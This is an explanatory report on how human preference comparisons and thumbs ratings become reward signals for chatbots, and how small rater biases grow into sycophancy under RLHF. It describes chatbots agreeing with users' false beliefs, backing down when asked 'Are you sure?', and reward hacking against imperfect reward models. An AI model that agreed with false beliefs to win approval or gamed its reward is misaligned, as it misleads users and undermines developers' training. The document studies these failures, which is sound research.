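# Side-by-side choices and thumbs-up ratings as training signals for chatbots, and how they bias model behaviour

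## How people's choices are collected and turned into a reward

Developers collect most human feedback, meaning people's judgements of a chatbot's answers, in two ways. They show someone two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better (a side-by-side comparison), or they put a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart button under a single answer and record whether the user presses it. They use these records to train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer, and then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

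Developers use people's choices late in a model's training. A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company then fine-tunes ChatGPT's model on good answers written by people or by earlier models, before starting reinforcement learning with reward signals from several sources.

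People's choices are most useful for tasks that have no single right answer to write down, such as a condolence letter as opposed to an arithmetic problem. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* recommends the method for subjective preferences that are "hard to define" with labels or worked examples alone. Preferences about warmth, praise, emoji, length and readiness to disagree are of this kind. A chatbot's stable habits in these areas are what people call its personality, so its personality depends a good deal on which responses people pick, whatever their reasons.

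The method was used on simulated robots and Atari games before it was used on chatbots. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which came closer to the behaviour they wanted. With about 900 answers, they trained a simulated robot to do backflips. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) applied the method to text, and its models summarised Reddit posts better than models ten times larger that had learned only from examples. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI then asked contractors to rank several answers to the same instruction, and used the rankings to train the InstructGPT models. These became the default in OpenAI's service for developers in January 2022, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*. Later that year Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had crowd workers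 converse with a model and pick the better of two replies at each turn, and they retrained on new comparisons about once a week. ChatGPT, released that November, was trained in much the same way as InstructGPT.

### Paid annotators

Paid annotators judge answers using guidelines that the developer writes. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators see a description of the character, the conversation so far, and the latest answer or answers. Some judge finished conversations from internal testing or from real users, while others chat with the character themselves and judge after every turn. Those who chat don't have to guess what the user wanted, as those judging finished conversations do, but they ask their questions because it is their job.

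Depending on the task, annotators rank two answers by how engaging they are, answer questions about quality, or rewrite a poor answer. Two questions stayed on Meta's form throughout, one on whether the answer refused unnecessarily and one on whether it was "templated", meaning that it used a recurring stock phrase. In a separate task, annotators mildly challenge a chatbot character to see whether it keeps to its description, and tag the answers that don't.

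Which answer counts as better depends on the guidelines. Meta asked which answer was more engaging. Anthropic's notice on model training lists quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy among the criteria its reviewers use to judge several answers to one prompt. People could easily rank the same two answers differently under the two sets of instructions, and the reward models would then differ too.

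The developer also chooses what annotators compare. Nie and colleagues removed near-duplicate prompts, ensured that at least 10% of the conversations were opening turns, and capped each character at 3% of the total. The alternative answers came from a pool of other models or from expert-designed instructions for rewriting. The team then filtered the pairs by how much the two answers differed in length and number of emoji, because a reward model that sees many pairs with large differences can learn to score answers by those features.

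An annotator's record can include the prompt, both answers, the choice, and sometimes tags and a rewritten answer. It doesn't include the consequences of using an answer, because the annotator never has to send the email or live with the advice. Using real conversations makes the prompts more realistic but sacrifices some privacy. According to WKNO's *OpenAI's effort to use human reviewers to evaluate ChatGPT raises privacy questions* (2026), people working with OpenAI review ChatGPT conversations to improve its models.

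### Two answers in a product or an arena

Some products occasionally give a user two answers instead of one. *Stupid Feature*, a user's post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the message ChatGPT has shown: "Which response do you prefer? Your choice will help make ChatGPT better". The person who chooses also wrote the prompt, usually because they wanted something.

AI Studio, Google's site for developers, has a feature called Inline Preference Voting, in which users choose between answers. According to Google's *Feedback*, the company stores the conversation history with any uploaded files, the answers shown, the user's vote, and technical details such as which model wrote an answer and with what settings.

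The reason for a vote usually isn't recorded, and sometimes no option on the screen is truthful. *Stupid Feature*, a user's complaint, describes two answers that differed only in a capital letter, and pairs in which both answers were wrong but the screen still asked for a winner. *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data* asks for a comment field and a layout that shows both answers without scrolling or cut-off edges. In *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, a third user reports deleting the chat whenever the choice appears. Three complaints can't show how common these problems are, but each describes a way for a click to be recorded without a real preference behind it, or for a preference to go unrecorded.

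A user's choice may also help decide whether a model is released, apart from any use in training the next one. OpenAI lists side-by-side preferences, thumbs ratings and usage patterns among the measures in its small A/B tests, which are live trials that randomly give users different versions of a model. The screen that made the third user delete the chat began "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT", which suggests a test of a model before release.

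An arena is a public site, separate from the chatbot product, where a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. Visitors can usually also call a tie or say both answers are bad. The site records the vote, both answers, and which models wrote them. Voters write their own prompts, but often to test the models rather than because they need an answer. The operators publish a ranking of models based on the votes, so developers have a reason to care about arena voters' tastes even when they never train on the votes.

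### Thumbs and hearts

Rating a single answer takes less effort than choosing between two, but it gives the developer less information. In Google's Gemini app, users can select "Good response" or "Bad response" and then pick a reason or write a comment (Google, *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*). In the Meta AI chatbot, users have to hold a finger on the message and select a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a Meta model to earn these hearts, which they found on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages.

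The other 99.9% get no feedback, which is hard to interpret. The answer may have been fine, or the user may never have noticed the button. Tahaei (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a collaboration with eBay, reviewed the feedback tools now used across the industry and found that they were hard to discover, used unclear terms and were designed with little attention to what users get out of them.

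Users also don't press the button at random moments. The hearts that Han and colleagues collected were concentrated in chats about recommendations and personal writing, and in chats where users were bonding with the AI. Users often gave a heart to end a conversation warmly, so some hearts are more a way of saying goodbye than a rating of the answer. And because users saw only one answer, there is no record of what they would have thought of another.

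Companies can also infer approval from behaviour. Nie and colleagues tried five user signals: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a written comment, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They used only the thumbs-up and the continued conversation to select training examples.

Researchers disagree, even within Meta, about whether annotators or users deserve more trust. Han and colleagues argue that annotators are a poor stand-in for users, whose goals and values often differ from those of experts following guidelines. Nie and colleagues made annotators' comparisons their main reward because user signals stayed noisy after extensive filtering, whereas a developer can control the quality and make-up of a set of comparisons. These positions are compatible, because annotators apply the developer's criteria with fairly little noise, while users give noisier signals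 based on their own criteria. Which source is worse depends on how much the two sets of criteria differ, and that probably varies a lot between products.

### From preference pairs to scores

A preference pair is the record of one comparison: a prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. It is purely relative. To get from many such pairs to a score for each answer, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has the score rA and answer B has the score rB, then

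P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. With a gap of 0.2, the probability that people choose the higher-scoring answer is 1/(1 + 0.82), or about 55%. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

The reward model, typically a language model with its final layer changed to output one number, learns to assign these scores. For each pair, the computer uses the formula to calculate the probability of the choice the person made, then sets the penalty to minus the natural logarithm of that probability. The penalty is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the model to lower the total penalty over the whole collection of pairs, which brings the gaps between scores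 into line with people's choices.

The predicted probability that a person will prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding 10 points to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a choice between two terrible answers teaches the reward model the same thing as a choice between two excellent ones. The user who complained about having to pick the better of two wrong answers was describing this limitation.

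The formula also gives each answer a single score, which ignores differences between people. If 55% of annotators choose A, the fitted gap is 0.2 whether all of them were nearly indifferent or 55% loved A and 45% hated it. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* collects related doubts from economics and psychology: preferences shift with time and context, and combining the preferences of people who disagree is itself a hard problem. A developer can model groups of people separately, but the standard method averages over them.

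A scorer can rate answers singly or in pairs. Nie and colleagues trained one of each kind, both starting from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The pointwise model scores one answer at a time, and the pairwise model compares two answers and predicts which one people will prefer. They trained the chatbot on the pointwise scores and evaluated it with both models, partly to guard against reward hacking, in which a chatbot earns a higher reward through some feature associated with approval instead of by giving better answers. A feature that inflates the results from one scorer may not inflate those from the other, although both learned from the same annotators and would share any bias those annotators had.

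### From single ratings to scores

A thumbs rating applies to a single answer, with no rejected alternative, so developers fit the ratings with a yes/no classifier. This model takes the conversation and the answer and estimates the probability that the user will press the button. When a developer uses such a classifier as a reward, it is called a user signal model. The training penalty has the same form as before, minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to what the user did.

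Nearly all messages receive no feedback, so a developer who needs negative examples has to count silence as a "no". Han and colleagues labelled an answer 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it did not, which gives a useful answer whose reader moved on without reacting the same label as a bad one. They also raised the share of hearts to 10% in a training set of a million examples, because at the natural rate of one in a thousand, a classifier could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting "no". This inflates the predicted probabilities, so an answer with a true 0.1% chance of receiving a heart is scored at around 10%, but it preserves the order of the answers, which is enough for ranking them.

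Another advantage of preference pairs is that both answers follow the same prompt, so the topic and the user's mood cannot explain why one of them won. A heart classifier learns from different answers in different conversations, so much of its accuracy can come from recognising the kinds of conversation in which people give hearts. That does not help it decide which of two replies to the same question is better. Worse, it may score replies highly for wording that is common in those conversations, even if people would have given hearts there anyway.

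In exchange, thumbs are cheap and come from the people the product is for. They also reach conversations that annotators rarely see.

### Training the chatbot against the reward

The developer then uses the reward model to train the chatbot. According to OpenAI, the chatbot writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated answers more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. The rating usually combines several signals. OpenAI's include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules of behaviour, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals affect how the chatbot behaves.

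Pushing for the highest possible reward would be a mistake, because the reward model has only learned from a limited range of answers and its scores become guesswork outside that range. Developers therefore charge the chatbot for moving away from where it started. In technical terms the chatbot is a policy, a probability distribution over answers, and the base policy is the chatbot before this stage of training. The aim is to maximise

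expected reward − (1/β) × KL(trained policy ‖ base policy)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the base policy. Each answer has a log ratio, which is the natural logarithm of its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the base policy. The KL divergence is the average of this log ratio over the answers the trained policy gives. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it rises more when the chatbot adopts an answer it used to give rarely. If the chatbot now always gives an answer that it used to give half the time, the divergence is 0.69, and if it used to give that answer once in a hundred times, the divergence is 4.6.

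The number β sets the optimisation pressure, or how hard training pushes the policy towards high-reward answers. When β is large, the penalty for moving away from the base policy is small. The best policy under this objective multiplies the base policy's probability for each answer by exp(β × reward) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the base policy gives answers A and B equally often, and the reward model scores A 0.2 higher than B. At β = 1 the trained policy gives A 55% of the time, which is also how often people would choose it over B. At β = 10 it gives A 88% of the time.

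Many research papers use β for the multiplier in front of the KL term, which is 1/β in this report. In those papers, a larger β means a weaker push toward higher reward.

A cruder method, best-of-N, does without the formula. The chatbot draws N answers and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. With N = 4, the winner comes from the top quarter of the chatbot's usual answers (as the reward model ranks them) about 68% of the time. This shifts the chatbot's output only mildly, since the KL divergence from the base policy is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 0.64 for N = 4. A company can use best-of-N whenever the chatbot answers, or it can train the chatbot on the winners so that it learns to write such answers on the first attempt. Han and colleagues trained on the winners over many rounds, with N = 4 and an added KL penalty. Nie and colleagues built a new set of winning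 answers from recent user traffic for every new version of their model.

Some methods skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains directly on the pairs. It raises the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one, using the base policy as the reference point. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, needs only single answers marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Neither method removes the influence of people's habits, because both still train on people's judgements.

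Once a company deploys the new model, users and annotators react to its answers, and their reactions become data for the next round. Nie and colleagues repeated this cycle through fifteen versions of their model.

### What the companies say about it in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve the right to train on thumbs feedback, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* with its accompanying questions and answers. At each company, clicking a thumb shares much more than the rating itself, and it can do so even if the user has otherwise declined to share chats for training.

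| Product | What a thumbs click sends | If the user has turned training off | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The entire conversation | OpenAI may still train on that conversation | The help article gives no period |
| Claude | The entire conversation, with custom styles and preferences | Feedback is a separate ground for training | Up to 5 years; Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID before using it |
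| Gemini app | The conversation and its files | Google uses the feedback and up to the last 24 hours of chats to improve the app | Up to 3 years for reviewed feedback, disconnected from the Google account |

Business customers have different terms. OpenAI does not train on their content by default. If an organisation that uses OpenAI's developer service opts in to sharing feedback, its members get a thumbs-down button in the Playground, a page for trying out models. Anthropic may train on commercial customers' sessions when they send feedback through the thumbs button. These terms probably increase the share of ratings that comes from people using the consumer apps.

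Anthropic is the most explicit about comparisons. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the technical report that accompanies a release, Anthropic says it engages crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* also lists data from users and crowd workers as a source. Google says that feedback from AI Studio, including preference votes, helps it develop machine-learning technologies. It also employs reviewers who read a subset of Gemini chats, judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. OpenAI's help article gives thumbs ratings as an example of feedback and does not mention side-by-side choices, although the ChatGPT screen told users that their choice would help improve the product. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models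 are developed* refers more broadly to information that users, human trainers and researchers provide.

The training-content summaries that companies publish under the European Union's AI Act add a little detail. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data from reinforcement learning among the text and image data, and says that chats may enter training through thumbs buttons, among other routes. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, includes human-preference data in the later stage of training. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that interactions in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, may be used in training, but mentions neither ratings nor comparisons. None of the three quantifies how much of the training relies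 on people's choices.

Most of this language only gives companies permission to train on a thumbs-up, without stating whether they did or how much it counted relative to other signals. But OpenAI did confirm in May 2025 that one update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

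## Theory: when a small bias in choices grows during training

A chatbot trained on people's choices can end up agreeing with them most of the time, even if they only slightly prefer answers that agree with them. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this happens and when the same training makes a chatbot agree less. They first took the reward as given and calculated how optimising for it changes behaviour, then traced the bias in the reward back to people's choices.

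In their paper, sycophancy means only agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or hinted at. In one of their prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that they think so but aren't sure. An agreeing answer confirms this, while a correcting answer explains that muscle can shrink but doesn't become fat. The definition excludes flattery and gushing praise, but the first step of the mathematics works for any habit that a developer can measure in an answer.

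### From the reward to the chatbot's behaviour

Ideal training, as described earlier, reweights the base policy's answers in proportion to exp(β × reward). Call the average of these weights under the base policy Z. Let g be any measurement of an answer, such as 1 if it agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. To get the average of g after training, weight each of the base policy's answers by exp(β × reward)/Z. Subtracting the average of g before training leaves

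change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(β × reward)) / Z

The covariance is positive when answers with a high g also tend to have a high exp(β × reward). So training makes a habit more common when it is over-represented among the base policy's high-reward answers, whether or not anyone meant to reward it. For example, emoji would spread if the base policy's clearer answers happened to contain more of them.

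For a yes-or-no habit such as agreement, the formula becomes

change in the agreeing share = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share of the base policy's answers that agree, m₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) among agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average among correcting answers. Under weak pressure, exp(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, and the change is roughly β × p × (1 − p) times the difference between the two groups' mean rewards. The direction then depends only on whether agreeing answers earn a higher reward on average than correcting ones.

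The factor p × (1 − p) is largest when the base policy gives both kinds of answer equally often, and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same kind. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base policy confident in its knowledge is almost unaffected, but this holds only under mild optimization pressure. If the base policy agrees 1% of the time and agreeing answers earn 0.2 more than correcting ones, the agreeing share is 3% at β = 5 but 36% at β = 20.

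Strong pressure also gives rare, high-reward answers more influence, because an answer's weight grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose the base policy agrees 30% of the time and every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1, while 99% of correcting answers earn 0 and the other 1% are superb and earn 5. Agreeing answers have a much higher mean reward, and their share rises to 32% at β = 1. At β = 2 it falls to about 1%, because the superb corrections now make up nearly all the answers. Under strong pressure, mean rewards alone therefore can't determine whether agreement rises or falls.

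Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule. If an answer's quantile U is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher, selection changes the average of g by N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)). This change depends on the order of the scores but not on their size.

### From people's choices to the reward gap

In a reward model trained on comparisons, the difference in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers comes from mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. A choice between two agreeing answers can't raise agreeing answers as a group above correcting ones.

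For each mixed pair, let q be the probability that people choose the agreeing answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds of that choice, ln(q/(1 − q)), equal the agreeing answer's score minus the other answer's score. If the formula fits people's choices, the average of these log-odds over all mixed pairs is exactly the difference in mean reward. Weak optimisation pressure makes the chatbot more sycophantic if this average, the tilt, is positive, and less sycophantic if it is negative.

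The bias is towards answers that agree with the user, whatever the user believes, so balancing the dataset politically wouldn't remove it. A reward model trained on as many prompts from climate sceptics as from climate activists could still learn to score agreement highly for both groups.

A majority preference for agreement doesn't guarantee a positive tilt, because log-odds give a lot of weight to lopsided losses. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers are pleasant and win 61% of their comparisons with corrections, while the other 10% are absurd and win only 1%. People then choose agreement in 55% of mixed pairs. The log-odds are 0.45 for the pleasant answers and −4.60 for the absurd ones, which gives a weighted average of −0.06, so agreeing answers receive a slightly lower reward on average than corrections even though they usually win.

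That negative number is little reassurance for a developer. If all the corrections earn the same reward, the agreeing share in this example rises from 30% to 38% by β = 1, because training drops the absurd agreeing answers and multiplies the pleasant ones. The average predicts the direction of change only under extremely weak pressure, below about β = 0.05.

The Bradley–Terry formula may also fit badly. It requires log-odds to add up, so that the log-odds of A beating C equal those of A beating B plus those of B beating C, and people's choices needn't obey this. Shapira and colleagues construct a set of four answers that breaks the rule. People's choices tilt towards agreement by 0.32 on average, yet the best-fitting rewards are 0.07 lower for agreeing answers. The researchers also prove a limit on how far this can go:

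reward gap ≥ tilt − ε / (δ × (1 − δ))

Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting choice probabilities on mixed pairs, and all the real and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If the tilt is 0.20 and the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, the theory guarantees a positive gap only when the average error is below 1.8 percentage points. A larger error doesn't by itself reverse the gap, but it removes the guarantee, so the theory is more dependable for large biases than for small ones.

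### How far a 55% preference can go

Suppose the base policy agrees that muscle turns into fat 30% of the time, and people choose the agreeing answer in 55% of mixed pairs. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers earn another. The gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, and the agreeing share after training is

0.3 × exp(0.20β) / (0.3 × exp(0.20β) + 0.7)

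The table also gives the share for the opposite case, where people choose the correction 55% of the time.

| β | Agreeing share if people lean towards agreement | Agreeing share if people lean towards correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 34% | 26% |
| 5 | 54% | 14% |
| 10 | 76% | 5% |
| 20 | 96% | 1% |

People never favoured agreement by more than 55 to 45, but training pushes the chatbot past that split, towards always giving the higher-scoring answer, as far as β allows.

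The shares stay the same even if rewards vary within each group, provided they vary in the same way in both. But this variation affects how far a given β moves the chatbot from the base policy. If rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, training at β = 5 produces a KL divergence of about 12.5 from the base policy, and training at β = 20 produces an enormous one of about 200. A developer would be more likely to reach the bottom rows in stages. Four rounds at β = 5, each starting from the latest model and with the same gap, have the same effect as one round at β = 20, and companies already retrain their chatbots repeatedly.

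Best-of-N is more sensitive to the assumption that all answers in a group get the same reward. Under that assumption, best-of-4 returns an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the four agrees, which is 76% of the time, even if agreeing answers score only a thousandth of a point higher. If scores within each group instead vary with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-4 raises the agreeing share only to about 34%, because it selects mostly on other differences between the answers. The damage from a small bias therefore depends a lot on what else the reward model scores.

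### Tests with real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from sycophancy tests by Sharma and colleagues. In these prompts, the user either suggests an answer or challenges the chatbot's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 agreeing answers when told to support the user and 64 correcting answers when told to put accuracy first. The researchers then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

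Agreeing answers had the higher mean reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer, and similar for reward models with 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Style may explain some of this, because an instruction to support the user probably changes an answer's tone and length as well as its content, and the researchers didn't control for tone or length.

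They then split the prompts by the direction of the tilt and applied best-of-N to answers from a different model. As N grew, agreement became more common on prompts where the tilt favoured it and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The same reward model measured the tilt and picked the winners, so the test mainly checked whether the tilt stayed the same when a different model wrote the answers. The test is weak evidence about where the tilt comes from, because the researchers didn't measure the choices of the people whose comparisons had trained the reward models.

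For the 60–70% of prompts with the opposite bias, more optimisation should make the chatbot better at correcting people. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, takes the paper to show that whether RLHF increases or reduces sycophancy depends on bias in the comparison data.

On those figures, if 35% of prompts tilt towards agreement and 65% tilt away, the chatbot still agrees about 30% of the time overall at β = 10. But it now agrees 76% of the time on the first group and 5% of the time on the second, and a benchmark that reported only the total would miss the change. In Shapira and colleagues' own test, however, the model agreed more often across the full set of prompts after reinforcement learning than before it.

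Newer reward models still have the problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked only at questions that a reward model got right when the user expressed no view. When the user suggested a wrong answer, four recent reward models favoured it in 24% to 58% of cases, and an older one in 63%. These figures count individual answers, not average rewards, so they aren't directly comparable with the 30–40% figure.

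Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tracked how a small bias grew during training. An AI judge, given instructions that emphasised either a value, such as supportiveness, or its opposite, rewarded a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The researchers picked 20 values because they were likely to make the judge favour agreement. After 10 training steps, the models trained to emphasise these values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than those trained on the opposites. The difference grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000.

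That is the predicted pattern of growth. The rewards came from an AI judge, which doesn't matter here because the first step of the theory applies to any reward. But 3 points is a modest effect, given that the values were chosen to produce an effect. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

### When the person who asked also judges

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why people would choose agreement over accuracy. A rater may prefer an answer that feels supportive or spares the user embarrassment, even without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may hold the same false belief and pick the answer that looks right.

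If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Suppose that one person in five believes that muscle turns into fat, that believers choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and that everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. Annotators drawn at random would choose agreement in 40% of mixed pairs, a tilt of −0.41. If the believers who wrote the prompts did the judging, they would choose it in 80%, a tilt of +1.39. The same answers would train a reward model to favour correction in the first case and agreement in the second.

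Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that feedback from prompt authors produces more sycophantic reward models and chatbots than feedback from independent annotators. Thumbs ratings, arena votes and choices between two answers in a product all come from prompt authors. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, not a mixed pair, so the relevant comparison would be how often agreeing and correcting answers each get a thumbs-up.

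The conjecture is plausible, but the paper that proposes it doesn't include a test. The dataset comparison by Bhattacharjee and colleagues offers weak evidence for it. In Chatbot Arena, where voters write their own prompts, they chose the more agreeable answer to mistaken moral or interpersonal claims 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture diverse values from annotators in five countries, annotators chose the less agreeable answer 2 points more often. The people, prompts and instructions all differed between the two datasets, so who wrote the prompts may not explain any of the difference. A proper test would show the same pairs of answers to the person who wrote each prompt and to a stranger.

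### The smallest penalty that stops the growth

A developer might want everything that preference training offers except the extra sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues express this as a constraint that, on prompts with a false belief, the trained policy may agree with the belief no more often than the base policy did. They then choose, from the many policies that satisfy this constraint, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary trained policy. To get this policy, the developer trains as usual but subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief.

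Subtracting λ multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by exp(−βλ), so the agreeing share becomes

p × exp(−βλ) × m₁ / (p × exp(−βλ) × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

This equals the original share p when exp(−βλ) × m₁ = m₀. Solving for the penalty gives

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

If m₁ is no larger than m₀, training isn't increasing agreement and the penalty is zero. In the muscle example, m₁/m₀ = exp(0.20β), so λ is about 0.20 at every β. The penalty cancels the gap, so the agreeing share stays at 30% however hard the developer trains. All agreeing answers to a prompt lose the same amount, so their ranking relative to each other doesn't change, and training can still make them clearer or better written.

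The chatbot still agrees with a false belief 30% of the time. The penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy but does not reduce any that the base policy already had.

Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues propose a single λ that holds average agreement at its original level, which would over-correct some prompts and under-correct others. They didn't test the penalty, though other researchers have tested similar ones.

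Detection is the harder problem, because the developer needs to know whether the user's belief is false and whether the answer endorses it, and both can depend on implication or selective framing. A chatbot trained hard against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. Agreement is also hard to isolate inside a reward model. When Fein and colleagues tried to remove it from their reward model's internal representations, they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong answers without reducing agreement with right ones or accepting some other drawback. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) adds that correcting one bias can redirect optimisation pressure towards another. It also reports that sycophancy and length are statistically associated in chatbots' answers, so a penalty on one could easily shift the other.

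### Over-optimising an imperfect reward model

Shapira and colleagues' theorems assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to learn any pattern of scores, and training that reaches the exact optimum, none of which is true of real training. Sycophancy can also arise without biased comparisons. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces some of it to the choice of teacher model, which generates the preference data, even when those data are neutral.

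Researchers had studied the effect of limited data before anyone had a theory of sycophancy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examines what happens when a developer keeps optimising against an imperfect reward model. Asking people to judge answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used the labels to train smaller proxy models. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

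The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, the gold score followed

best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)
reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. Under the best-of-N formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back where it started at d = a/b. The researchers chose that formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to N = 60,000.

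Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed the decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies learned almost nothing. A KL penalty kept the chatbot closer to the base policy, much as ending training early would have, but it didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from that policy.

Random error in the proxy can't fully explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, bell-shaped noise, optimisation would partly select for noise, so the gold score would rise more slowly but wouldn't fall. A fall requires more harmful errors, such as errors that are largest among the unusual answers that strong optimisation finds.

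*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that train directly on preference pairs, even though these methods have no separate reward model to exploit. The reinforcement-learning formula fits them too, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about ln M, further optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Doubling the data therefore raises the useful limit on K by only about 0.69.

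Tests of how the improvement depends on M used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted well for several sizes of proxy, with and without noisy labels. If the improvement were exactly proportional to √ln M, that 500-fold increase in data would raise it by about 40%.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats sycophancy and over-optimisation as results of the same process. Developers reduce complicated human aims to a single score, training pushes the chatbot towards answers where the score is wrong, and over repeated rounds the chatbot and its evaluator come to share blind spots.

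The two problems need different remedies, however. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model is right by definition, so the only errors occur where the proxy doesn't match it, and more comparisons reduce them. The bias that Shapira and colleagues describe is in people's choices. A reward model that predicted those choices perfectly would still have the bias, and more comparisons from the same people would only help the model learn it more precisely.

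## What annotators' recorded choices reveal

Researchers can use annotators' recorded choices to check which features of an answer predict that people will pick it. Most later work on sycophancy builds on Sharma, Tong and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). The team first tested five assistants made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and often backed down when the user asked "Are you sure?". Claude 1.3 admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions and GPT-4, the most robust, on 42%. All five had been trained with human feedback, so annotators' choices were a possible cause. But the assistants had much else in common, so the team then examined the choices directly.

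### Agreement in Anthropic's data

The choices came from hh-rlhf, a public collection of comparisons that Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gathered from crowd workers. Sharma and colleagues drew 15,000 pairs from the part about helpfulness and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features. It judged, for instance, which answer was more truthful, more empathetic, funnier or more authoritative, and which agreed better with the user's preferences, biases and beliefs. Each feature φ was coded +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were level. A logistic regression then estimated a weight α for each feature, using the Bradley–Terry formula with this gap between the two scores:

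α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

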